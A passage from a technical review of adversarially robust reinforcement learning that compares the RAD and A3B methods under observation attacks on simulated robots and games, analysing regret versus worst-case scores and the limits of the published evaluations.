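Here $K$ is the highest value of any state without an attack. The term $\Xi$ is the largest difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the next observations the agent would expect if $z$ were true and those it gets under attack. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, $K$ can be as high as 100. Even $\Xi = 0.01$ then allows an error of 99, almost as large as the maximum possible difference of 100 between the two values.

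Belaire and colleagues describe these differences in transitions as outside the agent's control and leave them out of the objective, but the agent has some control over them. At the bend, steering left leads to a safe road or a crash depending on the true state, whereas braking could stop the car in either case. C-ACoE does not count this advantage of braking if the immediate rewards are the same.

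A3B nevertheless did better than RAD in almost every test. On the motorway it scored 23.8 without an attack and at least 22.6 under attack. At *Pong* it scored 21 without an attack and at least 20.8 under attack. Liu and colleagues' method, which adapts over repeated runs against the same attacker, did better than A3B against PA-AD on three of the four simulated robots.

### High scores and low regret

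These experiments measured average scores under a few attacks, not maximum regret. An agent can score higher than another under attack and still have lost more because of it. The table uses Belaire and colleagues' results for the simulated robots. "Lowest" is the lowest average score under MAD, PGD and PA-AD, and "loss" is the score without an attack minus that lowest score.

| Robot | RAD, no attack | RAD, lowest | RAD, loss | A3B, no attack | A3B, lowest | A3B, loss |
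|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hopper* | 3,473 | 2,403 | 1,070 | 3,766 | 2,580 | 1,186 |
| *Walker2d* | 4,743 | 3,864 | 879 | 5,341 | 4,931 | 410 |
| *HalfCheetah* | 4,426 | 4,022 | 404 | 5,538 | 4,478 | 1,060 |
| *Ant* | 4,780 | 2,756 | 2,024 | 5,580 | 3,205 | 2,375 |

A3B scored higher than RAD on all four robots, with and without each attack. But on three of them its score fell more under attack, so it had more measured regret by the definition that started this line of work. Almost anyone would still choose A3B. If regret is instead measured against the best possible score with true observations, A3B has less of it on all four robots, but ranking policies by this regret is the same as ranking them by their lowest score, as maximin does. High scores under attack are therefore evidence of good worst-case value, and only indirectly of low regret.

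Even as evidence of worst-case value, the scores depend heavily on the attack. On *Hopper*, RAD beat WocaR by 1,273 points under MAD but by only 16 under PA-AD. Across the four robots, RAD's scores under PA-AD ranged from 31 points below WocaR's to 85 points above.

Belaire and colleagues also deliberately limited the attacks in the original tests. They trained each learned adversary for 10,000 frames, while the Atari agents had trained for about 3 million. During testing, they let the adversary act only at every second step in the driving tasks and every fifth step in the games, to reduce the number of critical failures, which they considered unhelpful for comparing methods. But critical failures determine maximum regret, so the true losses could be much larger than the measured ones.

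Some newer work tests agents against more attacks. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) scores each agent in a small grid world by its worst result over sets of up to 22 conditions. Against the worst of nine attackers, its method beat ordinary training on 27.8% of 500 random seeds, tied on 70.0% and lost on 2.2%. One set of 16 conditions includes a condition without an attack, which is useful because a policy can do worst when its observations are true. Even the worst of 22 results gives only a lower bound on maximum regret. An upper bound would require a guaranteed minimum score under every permitted attack, and *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) studies such guarantees.
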